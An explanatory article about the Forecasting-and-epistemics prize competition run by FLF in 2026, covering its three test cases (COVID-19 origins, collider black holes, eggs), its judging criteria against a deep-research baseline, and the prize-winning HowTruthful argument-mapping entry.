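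FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. It was willing to award several top prizes or none, and preferred a few large awards to many small ones. It expected to pay some entrants to continue their work afterwards, and estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would get such an offer. Entrants had six weeks, and could send in a plan by 21 June to hear whether it seemed on track for a prize.

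Sourbut and Jacobson argued that excellent investigations are rare mainly because they take so much work. FLF's *Judging Criteria* lists some that FLF admires, such as Elisabeth Bik's detection of suspect images in scientific papers and the Data Colada team's exposure of fraudulent datasets. Sourbut and Jacobson thought that such work depends more often on patience, an open mind and time to read the background than on brilliant insight, and that AI can supply much of the effort. Deep-research tools, which search many sources and write a report, already do some of this. But most of these reports suit only the person who asked and are of little use to the next investigator, whereas FLF wanted investigations to build on one another.

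### The three cases

FLF chose three questions that are difficult in different ways: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth, and whether eggs are good to eat.

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and the public record is enormous. Well-informed people have read the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, and new material keeps appearing. A tool has to help people without a scientific background find their way through the evidence, and stay useful as the debate develops.

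The black hole question is close to settled. Before the collider, a particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN, started up, some people feared that it would produce something catastrophic. The task here is to show what the reassuring answer depends on and where it is weakest. A familiar argument is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. That argument needs a further step, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably shoot straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. A tool that treats every question as evenly balanced would do badly here, because it would make the danger look more controversial than it is.

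The egg question is vague because the answer may depend on who is eating, how many eggs they eat, and what they would have eaten instead. Sourbut and Jacobson thought that working out what to ask, and what would count as an answer, could be more than half the challenge. This is in tension with their view that insight is seldom the limiting factor, because choosing the right question takes judgement as well as patience.

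The judges also planned to test entries on other difficult cases. This was a sensible precaution, because an entrant with six weeks and three known cases could easily build something that works only on those three.

### Twenty-three orders of magnitude

FLF's material for the COVID-19 case came mostly from a debate in early 2024. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, a project that applies probability theory to disputed questions, argued that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller argued that it passed naturally from animals to people (zoonosis). They debated for 15 hours, with $100,000 at stake. The two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, both held doctorates, and both decided firmly for Miller.

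The verdict did not lead other analysts to agree. According to Sourbut and Jacobson, six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave results spanning 23 orders of magnitude.

A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds of one explanation against another. For each piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by how many times as likely the evidence is under the first explanation as under the second. Multiplication makes modest disagreements grow quickly. Suppose one analyst considers a fact seven times as likely if the virus leaked, and another considers it twice as likely if the virus came from animals. Their numbers for that fact differ by a factor of 14. If they disagree this much, in the same direction, about 20 facts, their final odds differ by a factor of 14²⁰, or about 10²³.

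The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If several facts come from the same flawed survey of early cases, an analyst may count the same evidence more than once. Srinivasan's prediction market addresses this problem.

If the 23 orders of magnitude describe the odds, at least one of the six analysts must have given odds of more than 100 billion to one. Nobody should be that sure of an analysis this complicated. Suppose every analyst allowed a 1% chance that their whole method was unsound, and treated the two explanations as equally likely in that case. An analyst who was otherwise certain of one explanation could then give it a probability of at most 99.5% (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5), or odds of 199 to 1. This allowance alone would limit the gap between any two analysts to about 40,000-fold (199 × 199), which is less than five orders of magnitude, without any new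 evidence about the virus.

FLF listed this kind of allowance for error as one thing a good tool might provide. A tool may not make the analysts agree, but it could show which five or six judgements account for most of the gap between them, which is hard to work out from 15 hours of video. Rootclaim thought it lost partly because the live format greatly favoured the debater who had memorised more. A searchable record would reduce that advantage, whichever side was right.

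### One egg claim in three layers

FLF divided an investigation into ingestion, structure and assessment, the three layers that Goldhaber and Sourbut had proposed in December 2025. The call listed the jobs in each layer in more detail. The following example shows how those jobs fit together. Its claim about eggs, its studies and its figures are all invented.

A newspaper reports that eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease by 10%. During ingestion, an AI system records the claim, the newspaper and the date, and finds the study behind the article, in which researchers asked 50,000 adults about their diet and followed them for ten years. The system finds the same claim in a doctor's video and in a review that pools five studies. It also notes that the researchers observed what people chose to eat and did not assign diets.

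The system then connects these items. The study found that people who ate an egg a day had 10% more heart disease, whereas the newspaper wrote that the eggs caused it. These claims are similar but not identical, so the system stores them separately and records that the second relies on the first. A critic has pointed out that the egg eaters in the study also smoked more. The system links that objection to the newspaper's claim about causes, because the critic doesn't dispute what the researchers observed. A separate branch holds an argument about people with diabetes, who may respond differently.

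Assessment begins with a warning that the article, the video and the review all draw on the same study, so they are not three independent sources. The system identifies smoking as the crux, the question whose answer would most change the overall picture. It also reports that none of the sources looked at what people ate instead of the egg. For a reader deciding on breakfast, it might add that if 5 in 100 people like them develop heart disease within ten years, a 10% increase means 5.5 in 100, or one extra case for every 200 people. Readers who disagree about whether that increase matters can still use the same record.

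Mistakes in the early layers carry into the later ones. If the system had stored the newspaper's wording as the study's finding, the objection about smoking would have looked like an attack on the data, and even a careful assessment would have started from a false premise. FLF would reward work on a single layer but expected most entries to cover more than one, because it guessed that a tool had to work across the layers to be useful.

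Entrants could submit a written method, a working prototype, or a format for combining different people's investigations. Funders in this field have rarely offered to pay for criticism of their own ideas, but FLF also invited critiques showing that a promising approach fails. It thought these were unlikely to win the largest prizes without further work.

### Better than a tool anyone can use

The judges scored entries on seven criteria, and an entry could win a top prize by doing very well on only a few of them.

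| Criterion | What the judges looked for |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uplift | The entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case and doesn't hide uncertainty |
| Generalisability | It works on different kinds of question, including ones outside the three cases |
| Compounding and shareability | Another team could extend the results or combine them with someone else's |
| Scalability | It improves with better models, more computing power or more contributors |
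| Methodological transparency | A judge can follow, repeat and criticise the method |
| Adversarial robustness | The results hold up against biased readers and sources written to mislead |
| Insight | The entry changes how the judges think about the problem |

*Judging Criteria* told judges to try each tool on a question they were curious about, and to favour a clear method with a rough prototype over a polished product that nobody could explain. This improved on the quick demonstrations at the March 2025 hackathon. But judges were to read only about ten pages of each entry closely and could use AI to decide what else deserved attention, so entrants had some reason to write for language models as well as people.

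The most demanding instruction was that, before scoring an entry, a judge should put the same question to an off-the-shelf deep-research tool or investigate it carefully with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The entry had to be "meaningfully better than that". Without this comparison, a judge could easily credit an entrant with what the underlying model would have done anyway. Metaculus runs its own simple bots for a similar reason.

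The baseline rises whenever a company releases a better model. For example, an entry that beats the off-the-shelf tool in July could face a higher baseline a few months later.

| | Considerations the off-the-shelf tool finds | Considerations the entry finds | Entry's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, both using the current model | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| Later, entry still using the old model | 17 | 16 | −1 |
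| Later, entry using the new model | 17 | 18 | +1 |

An entry tied to one model may be worse than the free alternative within months, as happened to Metaculus's GPT-4o bot. Switching models restores the lead, but by a smaller margin because less remains to be found. FLF allowed for the risk of falling behind by rewarding entries that improve along with the models. The shrinking margin is harder to avoid, so a prize awarded in October is evidence about the tools available that summer.

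A shared record should stay useful longer than a clever set of instructions. If people who disagree about COVID-19 have spent months checking the links in a map of the evidence, a new model can't reproduce their scrutiny by searching the web. But better models also make it easier to start again, and someone who can get a thorough investigation in ten minutes has less reason to learn to use someone else's. FLF's hope that investigations will build on one another therefore depends on human checking being more useful than a fresh search, and the competition was too short to test that.

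The comparison also depended on the judge. Judges chose their own questions, and those who wrote better prompts would get a stronger baseline. On COVID-19 they had no agreed answer to score against, so they may have favoured whichever result read more convincingly. It would have been fairer, but much more expensive, to give the entry to one group of readers and a deep-research report to another, then test what each group had understood.

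### HowTruthful

FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October 2026. If this was all prize money and no prize exceeded the advertised $50,000, at least five entries won.

The developer Bruce Lewis won one of the smaller awards, $5,000, for an entry based on HowTruthful, an argument mapper Lewis had already built. Most argument maps are diagrams of circles and arrows, which become unreadable as they grow. HowTruthful gives every statement its own web page, with the arguments for and against it listed underneath. Each argument links to its own page, so a reader sees one small part of the dispute at a time. Every statement starts at 3, "debatable", on a scale from 1 to 5. The reader works down to statements that are easy to judge, rates them, and then works back up to the original question.

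Filling in such a map by hand is tedious because each statement has to make sense alone, so "it looks blue" must become "the sky looks blue". Lewis's entry, posted on LessWrong as *copy of my flf epistemic case study competition* (2026), adds written instructions that an AI agent can follow to turn documents and YouTube videos into linked statements. When a statement comes from a video, the agent cites the moment the speaker made it. Users choose the agent and can edit the instructions, because Lewis feared that people would suspect a single built-in AI of hidden bias.

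AI thus handles ingestion and structure, and a person does all the assessment. Lewis had previously rejected every idea for adding AI to HowTruthful, not wanting people to hand over their judgement. Lewis credits the change of mind to FLF's distinction between assessment and the other two layers (*$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, 2026). Without the competition, the AI part of the tool might not exist.

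Lewis tried the method on all three cases. An early version made an imperfect map of the egg question, and Lewis repaired one branch by hand. The black hole map came after another week of work on the instructions. The COVID-19 map took much longer and a lot of back and forth with Claude, and many of the improvements came from that work. The egg question was the vaguest and had the weakest result, but its map also came from the least developed version, so the result is little evidence that vague questions are harder for the tool.

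The COVID-19 case also shows how one person's work can build on another's. A user imports a map of the debate judges' decisions and then a second map, and HowTruthful joins the two wherever the same statement appears in both. This method is simple, but it seems to need identical wording. It would probably not join "Eggs raise cholesterol" and "eating eggs increases cholesterol", although FLF had specifically asked for ways to relate claims that are similar but not the same.

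Leaving assessment to people also has a drawback. If three arguments for a statement all rest on one study, the reader has to notice this. The study might appear under each argument, but only if the reader clicks far enough. An AI system could warn the reader about the overlap and still leave the rating to them.

The judges disagreed about the interface. In the comments Lewis quotes, some found its minimalism charming and useful, and they suggested that more work on the backend could turn a personal tool into one for many users. The comments are much more about the interface than the AI instructions. FLF put the entry in its lowest prize tier, "promising", which covers mild improvements and also partial contributions with components worth building on. The award is good evidence that FLF liked the idea, but weaker evidence that the AI instructions work better than a deep-research tool.

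Lewis has since made it possible to publish a whole tree of arguments with one click, and to copy someone else's tree while rating each statement differently. These changes address the judges' comments. Lewis also valued the company of the roughly 200 people who had joined the competition's Slack group, some of whom kept improving their own projects afterwards.

### A prize or a fellowship

FLF has now tried funding this work through both fellowships and prizes. The $200,000 in prize money works out to $1,000 for each of the 200 people in the Slack group, compared with a stipend of at least $25,000 for each fellow in 2025. Some of the 200 may only have been watching, but even if half of them never entered, the average would be only $2,000. Prizes cost the funder less because most of the work goes unpaid.

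A prize also lets a funder compare finished work on the same problems. The 2025 fellows produced a fact-checking bot, a national survey and a prediction market, and nobody could rank those on one scale. In the competition, every entrant knew the three cases, and the judges could compare each entry with the same free alternative. FLF could also benefit from existing projects. Lewis received $5,000 for adapting a tool whose earlier development FLF had not funded, and did not have to give up other work for 12 weeks to take part.

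But six unpaid weeks suit people who already have something to adapt. One reader who commented on FLF's LessWrong post had experience using language models for factual research and was thinking of taking time off to work on tools like these, but said that 19 July was too soon. A fellowship might have suited that person better. Fellowships can also support work that few entrants could afford to do on the chance of winning, such as an experiment as large as DeliberationBench.

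A funder also learns less about a person from a prize entry than from three months of contact, because the entrant submits only the version that worked. FLF's plan to offer further paid work to the best winners combines the two approaches by using the competition to choose whom to hire. The possibility of that work was worth little to most entrants, since someone with a 2% chance of a $50,000 prize had about a 1.5% chance of winning one and then getting the offer.

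Winning a prize doesn't show that anyone will use a tool. FLF saw itself as a potential user from the start. Sourbut and Jacobson wrote that they hoped to use the tools to help set FLF's strategy, and that great work could influence millions of dollars of spending a year. FLF is in a good position to check whether the tools change its decisions for the better. Before using a winning tool on a funding decision, FLF's staff could write down what they planned to do and why. They could then record what changed afterwards and, a year or two later, whether the change had been an improvement.
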